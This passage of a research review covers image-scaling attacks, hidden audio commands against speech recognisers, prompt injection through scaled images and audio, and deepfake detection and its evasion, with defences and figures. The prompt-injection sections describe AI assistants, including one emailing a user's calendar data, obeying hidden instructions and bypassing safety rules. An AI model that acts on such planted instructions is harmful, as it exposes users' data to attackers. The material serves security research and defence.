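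The second approach compares pixels. For example, the defender can clean the image with the median filter and measure how much it changes.

When the attacker replaced the whole picture, the best frequency method made no mistakes and the best pixel method was right 99.8 per cent of the time. Small hidden triggers were harder to find, and accuracy fell to 89.8 per cent for the best frequency method and 76.4 per cent for the best pixel method. The test used equal numbers of attack images and harmless ones, and both methods wrongly flagged only about 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The frequency method must therefore have found about 81 per cent of the attacks and the pixel method about 54 per cent. The claim in the study's summary that the pixel methods catch at least three out of four is too high.

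An adaptive attacker reverses the ranking. Adding false peaks to the spectrum reduced the accuracy of the best frequency method on whole-picture attacks to 62 per cent. The attack still succeeded 99 per cent of the time, though the images lost some brightness and contrast. Quiring, Müller and Rieck conclude that the pixel methods withstand such attackers, but they base this on how the methods work and on the 2020 tests of the median filter, not on a new experiment. They also concede that an attacker might spread a trigger over several parts of the image to evade the methods that detect small changes. They advise combining both approaches and using them alongside prevention.

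### Attacking the scaler and the model together

The Braunschweig tests assumed that the attacker wants to hide an entire picture. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, hid only the slight disturbance of an ordinary adversarial example. Their black-box attacker sees only the predicted class. Such an attacker normally tries random changes to find the direction in which the model is weak. Gao and colleagues restricted the search to changes that survive scaling, so that a few altered pixels in the large image have the greatest possible effect on the small one.

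They tested this on photos of 672 × 672 pixels, shrunk to 224 × 224 with OpenCV's bilinear method. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded under the same limit on visible change, adjusted for image size.

| What the attack exploits | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| The model only | 33% | 53% |
| The model and an unprotected scaler | 74% | 90% |
| The model and a scaler with the median filter | 39% | 67% |

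The median filter removed most but not all of the advantage. It works well when the attacker has to change a median by a large amount, for instance from the brightness of a cat's fur to that of a dog's nose. An adversarial example needs only a slight shift, and changing a few neighbouring pixels is enough to produce it. Three detection methods from *Decamouflage* also failed, because the changes were too small to stand out. Only the random filter remained effective; on average, it weights all pixels in the window equally, much as area scaling does.

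The set-up favoured the attacker because the scaling ratio was 3, an odd number, at which OpenCV's bilinear method uses only one pixel in nine. But the attack also worked on a commercial service from Tencent. With 3,000 queries per image, attacking the model alone succeeded in 22 per cent of cases, while exploiting the scaler as well succeeded in 52 per cent.

Gao and colleagues recommend scaling methods that are robust by design, such as area scaling, and advise against add-on filters. This supports the first of the two Braunschweig defences and weakens the case for the second. Even with robust scaling, an attacker can still use ordinary adversarial examples against the model.

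### Hidden text for AI assistants

A multimodal assistant, which reads images as well as text, may follow instructions in a picture, whereas a classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog only gives one wrong answer. Hiding instructions in material that such an assistant processes is called prompt injection.

In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this on commercial products in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. In one case, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When the software shrank the picture, the smaller version contained a visible instruction to email the user's calendar data to the attacker, and the assistant followed it. The user saw no preview of the smaller image, and the assistant did not ask for permission because the test used a standard configuration for connecting it to other services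 that approved all actions automatically. The attack also worked on Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the Genspark assistant, but the company gives no success rates.

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) automated the search for such images, using the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash to improve each attempt. They tested one model with 20 images. They report a success rate of 84.5 per cent in the abstract, but 87 and 91 per cent for two search methods in the results. The attack worked about equally well with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, which they take as a sign of a general weakness. But a scaling attack normally has to be tailored to the scaling method, and they do not report whether the same images also misled the model at full size, so some of the success may have nothing to do with scaling.

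Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They used an image generator to weave text into busy scenes such as foliage or woven cloth. They counted an attack as successful only if a model failed to read the text at 512 × 512 pixels but read it in a smaller version. Across four commercial models, attacks succeeded in 58.8 per cent of cases at 64 × 64 pixels, 17.7 per cent at 128 × 128 and 5.6 per cent at 336 × 336. The attack thus depends on extreme shrinking, and they do not claim that real systems shrink images to 64 × 64.

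They also placed the pictures on web pages that an AI agent had to use. The table compares the results with a baseline.

| Model behind the agent | Read the hidden text, baseline | Read the hidden text, attack | Acted on the attacker's behalf, baseline | Acted on the attacker's behalf, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 37.3% | 67.7% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 30.3% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

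With 300 cases per model, the attack raised the number of harmful actions from 7 to 12 for one model and from 5 to 11 for another. A model that reads an instruction does not always obey it. The Gemini CLI demonstration succeeded under conditions more favourable to the attacker, with an assistant that could act without asking the user.

### Is robust scaling enough?

Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling wherever its blurring does no harm. Trail of Bits considers looking for the least vulnerable scaling method unreliable and would rather limit the size of uploads than shrink images. If a system transforms an image, the company says, users should see a preview of what the model receives. Above all, it says, text in a picture should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit consent.

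Trail of Bits argues that attacks are not limited to nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. This is a weak argument against area scaling, which weights every pixel equally, and the company reports no successful attack on it. The Braunschweig advice still looks sound against the kind of attack Xiao and colleagues discovered.

The pictures made by Zhao and colleagues work differently. Their hidden letters appear to be part of the coarse pattern of light and dark, which averaging preserves while removing the fine texture that disguises them. In a separate test with 100 images, area scaling and a simple median filter each lowered the success rate only from 68 to 67 per cent. This does not contradict the 2020 results, which concerned whether people could see the target in the large image. Zhao and colleagues tested only whether a model could read the text there, and they do not claim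 that it is invisible to people. Its visibility may not matter when an agent browses the web by itself, since there may be no person looking at the image.

Their own defence, ScaleGuard, compares the text that a model reads in the full-size image with what it reads in nine smaller versions, and rejects the image if text repeatedly appears only in the smaller ones. It reduced the attack's success rate from 61 to 24 per cent, and from 43 to 15 per cent after the attackers had adapted to it once. It rejected none of 110 harmless images, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of 1 or 2 per cent. The model also has to do ten readings per image.

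Trail of Bits' other suggestions have gaps too. A limit on upload size would have to be very strict to exclude a 512 × 512 pixel image, and a preview helps only if someone looks at it. Asking for consent is the most general protection, because it does not depend on how the text was hidden. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows an attack that does not need scaling. It puts two unrelated pictures into one JPEG file, so that software reads one while a person with a high-contrast display sees the other.

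## Can a speech recogniser be made to hear what people do not?

Speech recognisers process parts of a recording that people cannot hear, and researchers in Bochum used this to hide commands in speech, music and birdsong. People and the recogniser receive the same recording, whereas an image-scaling attack gives people and software different versions of a picture. The researchers later built a recogniser that ignores inaudible sound, so an attacker has to make audible noise.

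### From sound to text

The Bochum researchers attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser popular in research. They also partly reverse-engineered the software of an Amazon Echo, a loudspeaker with a voice assistant, and concluded that it used Kaldi too. Kaldi turns sound into text in three steps:

1. It cuts the recording into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and calculates how much energy each frame has at each frequency.
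2. A neural network estimates how probable each speech sound, or phone, is in each frame.
3. A search combines these probabilities with a dictionary and a model of likely word sequences, and returns the most probable sentence.

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, but an attacker who wants a particular sentence from Kaldi has to make its network recognise a whole sequence of phones, across about 500 frames in a five-second recording. Newer end-to-end recognisers replace most of Kaldi's steps with a single neural network that outputs text directly.

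### How one sound hides another

People cannot hear a quiet sound when a much louder one of similar frequency is playing. This effect is called masking, and MP3 compression uses it to discard parts of a recording that listeners would not hear. Masking can last up to a few hundred milliseconds after the loud sound stops.

Suppose a recording contains a single tone of 1,000 Hz at 60 decibels (dB). An increase of 10 dB means ten times the energy. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a simplified formula for the level T below which the tone hides other sounds:

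T = L − (6.025 + 0.275·b) − s·d

L is the level of the tone, b is its position on the Bark scale, which divides the range of human hearing into 24 bands, and d is the distance from the tone on that scale. The slope s is how quickly masking weakens with distance. For a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, b is about 8.5, so the threshold at the tone's own frequency is 60 − 8.4 = 51.6 dB. The threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies but, for a tone this loud, by only 19.6 dB per Bark towards higher ones.

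| Frequency | Distance from the tone | Hearing threshold in silence | Hearing threshold with the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz | 1 Bark below | 4 dB | 25 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 0 | 3 dB | 52 dB |
| 1,170 Hz | 1 Bark above | 3 dB | 32 dB |
| 2,000 Hz | 4.6 Bark above | 0 dB | 0 dB |

According to this model, an attacker could add 30 dB of noise at 1,170 Hz without anyone hearing it. The same noise would be just audible at 850 Hz and easy to hear at 2,000 Hz. Real speech contains many loud frequencies that change from moment to moment, so an attacker needs a separate threshold for every frequency in every frame.

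### An attack that follows the threshold

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues built these thresholds into a white-box attack on Kaldi in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018). The attacker chooses a harmless recording and a target sentence. An alignment step assigns the sentence's phones to frames of the recording so that the sentence fits the recording as well as possible. The attack then changes the recording in many small steps, each following the gradient that makes the target sentence more probable.

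The attack calculates the hearing threshold H once, from the original recording. At every step it compares H with the level D of the noise added so far:

headroom = H − D + λ

The attacker uses λ to set how far the noise may exceed the threshold. The attack scales each change by the headroom below this limit and makes no change where there is none. If λ is 0 and the noise in the example has reached 22 dB at all four frequencies, the headroom is 30 dB at 1,000 Hz, 10 dB at 1,170 Hz and 3 dB at 850 Hz. At 2,000 Hz the noise is already 22 dB above the threshold, so the attack adds no more there.

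Schönherr and colleagues measured success by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the target sentence. At 0 per cent, Kaldi returns exactly the sentence the attacker wanted. The rate can exceed 100 per cent when Kaldi returns many extra words. The table shows the results for speech recordings after 500 steps.

| Allowed excess λ | Word error rate for the target sentence | Average noise above the threshold |
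|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.7% | 4.7 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

With 500 steps, the attack thus worked well only if the noise could exceed the threshold considerably. A λ of 20 dB permits a hundred times as much energy as the threshold. Strict limits hindered the attack less when it ran for more steps. In another experiment, the researchers paired recordings and sentences at random and allowed up to 5,000 steps. The attack produced the exact sentence in 98 per cent of cases for speech with λ at 40 dB, and in 91 per cent for music with λ at 0 dB, the lowest rate. However, each step can add noise, and the researchers advise against using more than 500.

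The attack also worked best when the hidden sentence had no more than about four phones per second of recording. That is enough for a useful command, and one of the hidden sentences was "deactivate security camera and unlock front door". Preparing a ten-second recording took less than two minutes.

### What listeners noticed

Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people to transcribe original and altered recordings in a soundproof room. The listeners made errors in 12.6 per cent of the words in both types of recording, and none of them recognised a hidden sentence. In a second test, 27 people rated the sound quality of altered recordings next to the originals. They preferred the attacks that used hearing thresholds to those that did not, but they usually rated the original higher still. Only one recording of birdsong came close to its original. The noise was therefore often audible in a direct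 comparison.

A victim would not have the original recording for comparison. Qin and colleagues tested that situation by attacking Lingvo, an end-to-end recogniser. Their attack first finds a quiet disturbance that produces the target sentence, then reduces any part of it above the masking threshold. It succeeded with all 1,000 recordings. When people heard one recording at a time, they reported background noise in 23 per cent of the altered recordings and 19 per cent of the originals, a difference that may be due to chance. When they heard both versions, they picked the original 66 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

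Both attacks were white-box, and both groups fed the files directly into the recogniser. Even small changes to a file can spoil such an attack. When the Bochum researchers converted their recordings to MP3, Kaldi returned neither the original sentence nor the hidden one.

### Playing the attack in a room

A microphone picks up sound directly from a loudspeaker and again as echoes from the walls and furniture. The room impulse response h lists the delay and strength of these echoes. If a room had a single echo, half as strong as the direct sound and three time steps later, the microphone would record:

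xₕ(n) = x(n) + 0.5 · x(n − 3)

Real rooms have thousands of such terms. Qin and colleagues found that their inaudible attack never succeeded in simulated rooms unless they designed it to account for echoes.

Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, prepared recordings for rooms that the attacker has never seen. Their white-box attack looks for a recording x′ that makes the target sentence y′ probable on average over many simulated rooms:

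maximise over x′: the average of P(y′ | x′ ∗ h) over random rooms h

The symbol ∗ stands for adding the echoes. The program picks a new room every ten steps, with random dimensions, echo duration, and loudspeaker and microphone positions. Preparing a ten-second recording could take 80 minutes.

The researchers then played the recordings to Kaldi through a real loudspeaker. The table gives results for 20 recordings per test, prepared with the longest simulated echoes.

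| Room | Word error rate for the target sentence | Exact sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, short echo | 33.3% | 2 of 20 |
| Laboratory, short echo, noise limited by hearing thresholds | 69.6% | 2 of 20 |
| Laboratory, long echo | 68.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Lecture room | 40.0% | 2 of 20 |
| Lecture room, loudspeaker under a table | 71.3% | 0 of 20 |
| Meeting room | 55.3% | 1 of 20 |
| Office | 74.0% | 1 of 20 |
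| Office, loudspeaker outside the open door | 82.7% | 1 of 20 |

Most recordings failed, and the best result in any test was five out of 20. The successful recordings made without hearing thresholds were also noisy. In the recordings used for most of the table, the speech averaged only about twice the energy of the noise. Schönherr and colleagues argue that an attacker needs just one success and can prepare many recordings and choose the best. This is plausible for someone who can test them on an identical recogniser, although a recording that works in one room may fail in another.

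They also conclude that a general attack is more likely to succeed than one tailored to a known room. The word error rates support this, but the number of sentences transcribed exactly does not. The general attack succeeded five times with speech and the tailored one twice, but the tailored attack did better with music and birdsong, and each succeeded six times out of 60 overall. Knowing the room did not help much, which is still useful to an attacker who wants to reach many homes through a broadcast or an online video.

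Qin and colleagues also had to compromise between secrecy and robustness. When they adapted their attack to echoes, it succeeded in 63 per cent of cases in simulated rooms, but this fell to 50 per cent when they also made it less audible. Listeners still reported noise in 83 per cent of the less audible recordings, compared with 6 per cent of the originals. The attack did not succeed with a real loudspeaker.

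### Dompteur: making attacks audible

No recogniser can rule out every attack, because an attacker can always replace the harmless recording with the spoken command. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, therefore accepted that some attacks would succeed and tried to make them audible. Dompteur, French for "tamer", is a version of Kaldi with two filters. The first removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which contribute little to speech. The second removes everything that masking would hide from a listener. It keeps a value S in the frequency representation only if

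S > H + Φ

where Φ is a safety margin. In the example with the 1,000 Hz tone, noise of 30 dB at 1,170 Hz disappears because the threshold there is 32 dB. With a margin of 12 dB, noise would have to exceed 44 dB to get through. The researchers trained the recogniser from scratch on filtered recordings, so that it would learn to manage without the missing parts.

A larger margin also removes faint sounds that people can hear, which makes the recogniser less accurate. On ordinary speech, the unmodified Kaldi had a word error rate of 5.90 per cent. The frequency limits alone lowered this to 5.55 per cent. Adding the masking filter raised it to 6.10 per cent without a margin and 7.83 per cent with a margin of 14 dB, about a third higher than for unmodified Kaldi.

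Eisenhofer and colleagues tested whether Kaldi uses inaudible sound. Its error rate rose from 5.90 to 8.74 per cent when they removed the inaudible parts of the recordings. Dompteur's rose only from 6.10 to 6.33 per cent when it received unfiltered recordings, which suggests that it had learned to ignore what people cannot hear. Part of Kaldi's increase may instead have occurred because it was not trained on filtered recordings.

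The original Bochum attack never worked against Dompteur, because the filter removes the parts of the sound where that attack hides its noise. The researchers then built an adaptive attack that changes only the parts of the sound that pass through the filters. They used it to try to hide "send secret financial report" in 50 five-second recordings of speech. The last column compares the energy of the speech with that of the noise in successful attacks; a negative value means the noise was stronger.

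| Target | Successful attacks | Speech compared with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, ordinary attack | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with hearing thresholds | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, no margin | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, margin of 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin of 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, margin of 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, margin of 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

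Dompteur's main published result is that attackers had to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. This is the difference between the hidden attack on Kaldi and the attack on Dompteur with a margin of 12 dB, so it is based on only two successful recordings. The full table is better evidence, because attacks became both rarer and noisier as the margin grew.

Removing only what people cannot hear, without a margin, did not stop the attack, which succeeded with every speech recording and all 50 music recordings. With music, it needed less noise than the ordinary attack on Kaldi. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a margin of at least 12 dB against a white-box attacker, which lowers accuracy by at least 1.82 percentage points. They expect a smaller margin to suffice against attacks through a loudspeaker, but they did not test this. They also caution that attacks using other recordings or sentences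 might still succeed against the 14 dB margin.

In an online listening test, 355 people rated recordings of speech, music and birdsong. They could easily tell the attacks on Dompteur from the originals and from the hidden attacks on Kaldi. The researchers chose the cleanest attacks on the version with a 12 dB margin, which makes the result more convincing.

Audible noise does not always alert people to an attack, because they may blame a poor connection or be out of the room. Eisenhofer and colleagues ultimately want to force attackers to change a recording so much that a listener understands the hidden command.

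### Whisper and speech-capable language models

Recognisers have since become much better at coping with everyday noise. One of the best known is Whisper, which OpenAI trained on a very large collection of roughly labelled recordings in many languages. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), a study of attacks on speech recognition, reports that robustness to noise does not automatically protect against deliberate attacks, and reviews earlier work that found Whisper highly vulnerable.

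Some attacks on Whisper use a short sound that can make the model end its transcript too early and leave out the rest of the speech, which is a simpler goal than making it transcribe a chosen sentence. The same sound works with many recordings. The Bochum researchers had to calculate new noise for each recording, and in 2018 they did not know whether universal attacks on speech recognisers existed. Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, confirmed that for smaller versions of Whisper an attacker can make the sound less audible and keep most of its effect.

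Speech-capable language models answer or act on what a user says, so an attacker can aim for a harmful response instead of a false transcript. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) applied the masking threshold to a model that listens and speaks at the same time. With noise up to the threshold, a white-box attacker obtained the desired response in 91.7 per cent of trials, silenced the model in 88.4 per cent and bypassed its safety rules in 76.2 per cent. The rate for the desired response fell to 46.3 per cent in an over-the-air test, where the attack had to allow for echoes and background noise. These rates are higher than those of *Imperio* but not directly comparable, because Shamsaie and Modarressi counted any response with the right kind of meaning as a success, while *Imperio*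 required every word to be correct.

Attackers may also need less knowledge than before. Many of these systems consist of an encoder, which turns sound into numerical vectors, and a language model that processes them. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) steered the answers of Qwen2-Audio without access to its language model, using one disturbance that worked for different speakers and recordings. The attacker still needs white-box access to the encoder. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a white-box method to hide harmful requests in ordinary-sounding recordings, with average success rates of 60 to 78 per cent on five models.

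The attacker may not need to know what the user will say. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) prepared recordings with hidden instructions that work alongside user requests the attacker has not seen. They shaped the disturbance to sound like natural reverberation, which had spoiled the early attacks.

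### Defences for current systems

Eisenhofer and colleagues say their filters would suit any recogniser, but tested them only on Kaldi. Their argument for training the model on filtered sound, instead of just cleaning up its input, still applies. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), which presents an attack on speech language models, reports that compression can weaken the attack, as it did in Bochum in 2018. It also warns that an attacker who expects compression can account for it. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) is about such attacks.

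Shamsaie and Modarressi also use masking for defence, but they add noise rather than delete inaudible sound. During training, they add noise shaped like the masking threshold, along with noise in the model's internal representation of the sound, and train the model to respond as it would without the noise. This reduced how often an attacker who knew the defence got the desired response from 91.7 to 8.3 per cent, and from 46.3 to 4.7 per cent over the air. Conventional adversarial training reduced the first figure only to 19.4 per cent. Speech quality fell by 2.3 per cent, and the word error rate rose from 7.4 to 7.7 per cent.

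The defence also has a mathematical guarantee, but only for a slower variant that evaluates 1,000 noisy versions of each input. The guarantee covers noise about 26 dB below the masking threshold, far weaker than the attacks in the experiments. The low success rates therefore depend on how good those attacks were, and a stronger adaptive attack could raise them.

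## Do generated images and speech leave traces in their frequencies?

Many image and speech generators leave regular traces in the frequencies of their output. People rarely notice these spectral artifacts, but software can find them. Researchers in Bochum used them to detect deepfakes, which are realistic media made or altered by neural networks. The detectors work very well on unmodified files from familiar generators, but much less well on files from new generators or files that someone has compressed, blurred or deliberately altered to remove the traces.

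### Splitting a picture into waves

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) describes a row of pixels as a sum of waves. For N pixels with brightness I(x), numbered from 0 to N − 1, the strength of wave k is, apart from a constant factor:

D(k) = Σₓ I(x) · cos[(π/N) · (x + ½) · k]

D(0) is the sum of all the brightness values, and D(k) measures finer detail as k increases. For a whole image, a program transforms the columns and then the rows. The table compares two rows of four pixels.

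| Row of pixels | D(0) | D(1) | D(2) | D(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 110, 120, 130 | 460 | −31.5 | 0 | −2.2 |
| 105, 105, 125, 125 | 460 | −26.1 | 0 | 10.8 |

Both rows get brighter from left to right. The second is an enlargement of two pixels, with values 105 and 125, each copied once, and it contains nearly five times as much of the finest wave as the first.

Image generators enlarge pictures in similar ways. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. The generator starts from a short list of random numbers and enlarges (upsamples) the result in several steps. Each time it doubles the image's size, it has to fill gaps between the known pixels. If it filled them with zeros, the spectrum would contain the original low frequencies and a mirrored copy of them among the high ones. This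 is the counterpart of the aliasing that occurs when software shrinks an image. Filling the gaps with copies or averages of nearby pixels weakens the mirrored copy but doesn't remove it. Repeated doublings leave such copies at regular distances in the spectrum, where they can form a grid.

### The Bochum detector

In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) averaged the spectra of 10,000 images per generator, using faces from StyleGAN and dogs from BigGAN, ProGAN, StyleGAN and SN-DCGAN. Photographs have little energy at high frequencies. The StyleGAN faces had more, and the spectra of the generated images often showed a grid.

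A linear classifier using image frequencies distinguished StyleGAN faces from photographs with 100 per cent accuracy on 10,000 test images. The same kind of classifier using pixels reached 75.8 per cent.

To test whether upsampling caused the frequency traces, the researchers trained three versions of StyleGAN on pictures of bedrooms, changing only the upsampling method.

| How the generator fills gaps | Linear classifier on pixels | Linear classifier on frequencies |
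|---|---|---|
| Copies the nearest pixel | 74.8% | 98.2% |
| Smooths over three pixels | 62.1% | 86.0% |
| Smooths over five pixels | 52.6% | 84.2% |

More smoothing made the grid fainter and the images harder to detect, as the explanation predicts, but a small neural network still identified all of them.

Such a network can also identify which generator made an image. Given photographs and the output of four GANs, it identified the source with 99.6 per cent accuracy for bedrooms and 99.1 per cent for faces. The researchers then altered about half of the bedroom images to imitate what happens to pictures online.

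| Alteration | Accuracy after training on clean images | Accuracy after training on altered images too |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 83.5% | 98.8% |
| JPEG compression | 71.9% | 94.8% |
| Blurring | 61.4% | 93.6% |
| Noise | 49.0% | 89.6% |
| Combination | 67.8% | 92.2% |

These figures make the network look more robust than it was, because half of the test images were unaltered. If it still got nearly all of those right, an accuracy of 49 per cent means it misjudged almost every noisy image. Training on altered images helped a lot, but a defender has to anticipate the alterations.

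Frank and colleagues expected their method to keep working because GANs cannot easily avoid upsampling. They tried to train a GAN to produce natural spectra by adding a penalty or a second discriminator for frequencies, but neither worked.

### Generated speech

Speech generators usually work in two stages. One model turns text into a spectrogram, a chart of frequencies over time, and a second model, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into sound. In *WaveFake*, Frank and Schönherr (2021) published 117,985 generated clips, about 196 hours of speech, from six types of vocoder. Most of the clips recreate recordings by one English and one Japanese speaker, so researchers can compare them with the originals. The generated clips differ from the originals mainly in the high frequencies, and listeners generally cannot hear the difference.

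The data set comes with two kinds of detector. A Gaussian mixture model calculates whether a clip's frequencies are more typical of real or of generated speech. RawNet2 is a neural network that processes the sound wave directly. Frank and Schönherr measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a detector misses generated clips at the same rate as it flags real ones, and which would be 50 per cent for random guessing.

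When trained on a single vocoder, the best mixture model had an average error rate of 6.2 per cent over all test sets, and the best RawNet2 model had one of 25.8 per cent. The researchers then trained on all the English vocoders except one. The table shows the error rates for two vocoders with and without their audio in the training data.

| Vocoder tested | Detector | Included in training | Left out |
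|---|---|---|---|
| HiFi-GAN | Mixture model | 3.9–5.3% | 4.7% |
| HiFi-GAN | RawNet2 | 4.6–9.8% | 19.6% |
| MelGAN | Mixture model | 17.6–23.1% | 22.0% |
| MelGAN | RawNet2 | 0.1–1.3% | 0.8% |

RawNet2 did much worse on HiFi-GAN when its training data did not include that vocoder. Leaving out MelGAN did not cause a similar drop, probably because the training data still included a larger version of MelGAN. The mixture model performed about the same whether or not the vocoder was in its training data.

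The neural network, RawNet2, also performed poorly when the language or recording conditions changed. Three of the seven RawNet2 models had error rates between 76 and nearly 100 per cent on Japanese speech, so they rated most generated clips as more genuine than the real ones. In a simulated phone call, RawNet2's error rate rose sharply, while the mixture models' was at most 0.3 per cent. These results come from only two speakers and vocoders that are now at least five years old, so the error rates may not apply to current voice cloning.

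### Why diffusion models escaped the older detectors

Diffusion models, which power image services such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, start from random noise and remove it step by step. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (Ricker, Damm and colleagues, 2022) tested three GAN detectors on images from five GANs and five diffusion models. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the best detector found 99.7 per cent of the GAN images but only 25.7 per cent of the diffusion images. It found 1.1 per cent of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is no better than chance.

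Four of the five diffusion models left almost no grid pattern in the frequencies of their images, but retrained detectors could still recognise the images. A detector trained on images from all five diffusion models found 94 per cent of the GAN images, whereas one trained on images from all five GANs found only 26 per cent of the diffusion images. Ricker and colleagues think this is because GANs leave such conspicuous patterns that a detector trained on their images learns little else.

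Their images had a different flaw, too little energy in the highest frequencies. The likely reason lies in the training. At step t, the model receives a noisy image

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the original, ε is random noise and aₜ sets how much of the original remains. The network ε_θ learns to predict the noise by minimising the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

over all steps. Fine detail appears only in the last steps of generation, when little noise is left and predicting it is hardest. A theoretically more exact training goal would give these steps extra weight, but the simpler one produces better-looking pictures. In one model with 1,000 steps, the spectrum was closest to that of photographs about ten steps before the end. The remaining steps removed visible noise and too much fine detail with it.

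### AEROBLADE

The fifth diffusion model did leave a clearly visible grid, though it was weaker than the GANs' grids. It was a latent diffusion model, which removes noise from a small compressed version of the image and then enlarges the result. An autoencoder's encoder compresses images, and its decoder restores them. Stable Diffusion is also a latent diffusion model.

Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, used the autoencoder itself as a detector, which requires no training. They pass an image x through the encoder and decoder and measure how much it changes:

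Δ(x) = minᵢ d(x, decoderᵢ(encoderᵢ(x)))

The distance d compares how a neural network for image recognition responds to the two versions. The detector takes the minimum over several autoencoders because the defender does not know which generator made the image. A generated image has already come out of a decoder, so a matching autoencoder can reproduce it almost exactly. A photograph usually contains details that the autoencoder cannot reproduce, so it changes more.

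The researchers tested AEROBLADE on 1,000 images from each of seven generators, including three versions of Midjourney, whose autoencoder is not public. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, it detected between 96 and 99.9 per cent of the images from each generator. That false-positive rate would still be too high for screening a social network, because if one image in 100 were generated, about five out of six alarms would be false.

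AEROBLADE depends on a suitable autoencoder. When it used only the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 2, it had trouble distinguishing Stable Diffusion 1 images from photographs. Simple pictures such as logos are also hard to classify, because an autoencoder reproduces them well even when they are real. Compression, blurring and noise can reduce its performance, and a rival detector trained on altered images was less affected.

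Another rival, DIRE, labelled almost every image as generated. Ricker and colleagues suspect that its developers had stored the real training images as JPEG files and the generated ones as PNG files, which are lossless. DIRE would then have learned to recognise the file format, which was only spuriously correlated with whether an image was generated.

### Removing the traces

A forger can try to clean an image before publishing it. Wesselkamp, Rieck and colleagues (2022), in *Misleading Deep-Fake Detection with GAN Fingerprints*, assumed an attacker who can generate images with a GAN but neither knows the detector nor can query it. One of their attacks simply deletes the highest frequencies. Another estimates the GAN's fingerprint F, the average difference between the spectra of generated images G and real images R, and subtracts it with strength s:

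F = average of D(G) − average of D(R)

G′ = D⁻¹(D(G) − s · F)

Here D is the DCT and D⁻¹ turns the spectrum back into an image. A third attack weakens only the strongest peaks. The table gives the share of images that passed as real, across four GANs and two data sets, with all alterations set to the same average image quality.

| Alteration | Bochum neural network | Bochum linear classifier | Detector by Joslin and Hao |
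|---|---|---|---|
| Delete high frequencies | 90–100% | 21–100% | 13–85% |
| Subtract the average fingerprint | 0% | 0–10% | 74–100% |
| Weaken the peaks | 0–100% | 1–100% | 5–72% |
| Ordinary blurring | 54–100% | 73–100% | 20–79% |

Every detector was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked in every case, and an attacker who cannot query the detector would not know which attack to choose. The figures for Joslin and Hao's detector also make the attacks look more effective than they were, because for several GANs the detector was hardly better than guessing even on unaltered images. Ordinary blurring often did almost as well as the specialised attacks, and sometimes did better.

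Wesselkamp and colleagues did not test a defender who retrains on cleaned images. The Bochum results on blurred images suggest that retraining would recover much of the lost accuracy, at least against known attacks. *Think Twice Before Detecting GAN-Generated Fake Images From Their Spectral Domain Imprints* (2022), a separate study of eight generators, also concludes that forgers can easily reduce frequency artifacts.

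### Can people tell the difference?

Most people can't reliably tell generated media from real media. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China between June and September 2022. Each participant judged about 30 items of one type, either speech, portrait photos or short news articles. Half of the items were generated, but the participants did not know the proportion. After removing unreliable responses, the researchers analysed data from 2,609 participants. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

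| Medium | USA | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 50.6% | 59.2% | 51.7% |
| Faces | 48.6% | 45.9% | 49.9% |
| News articles | 51.5% | 54.5% | 52.5% |

Participants judged most items to be human-made, whether or not they were. American participants judged 78 per cent of the generated faces and 74 per cent of the photographs to be real. The score for German speech may be higher because the generated audio sounded more robotic.

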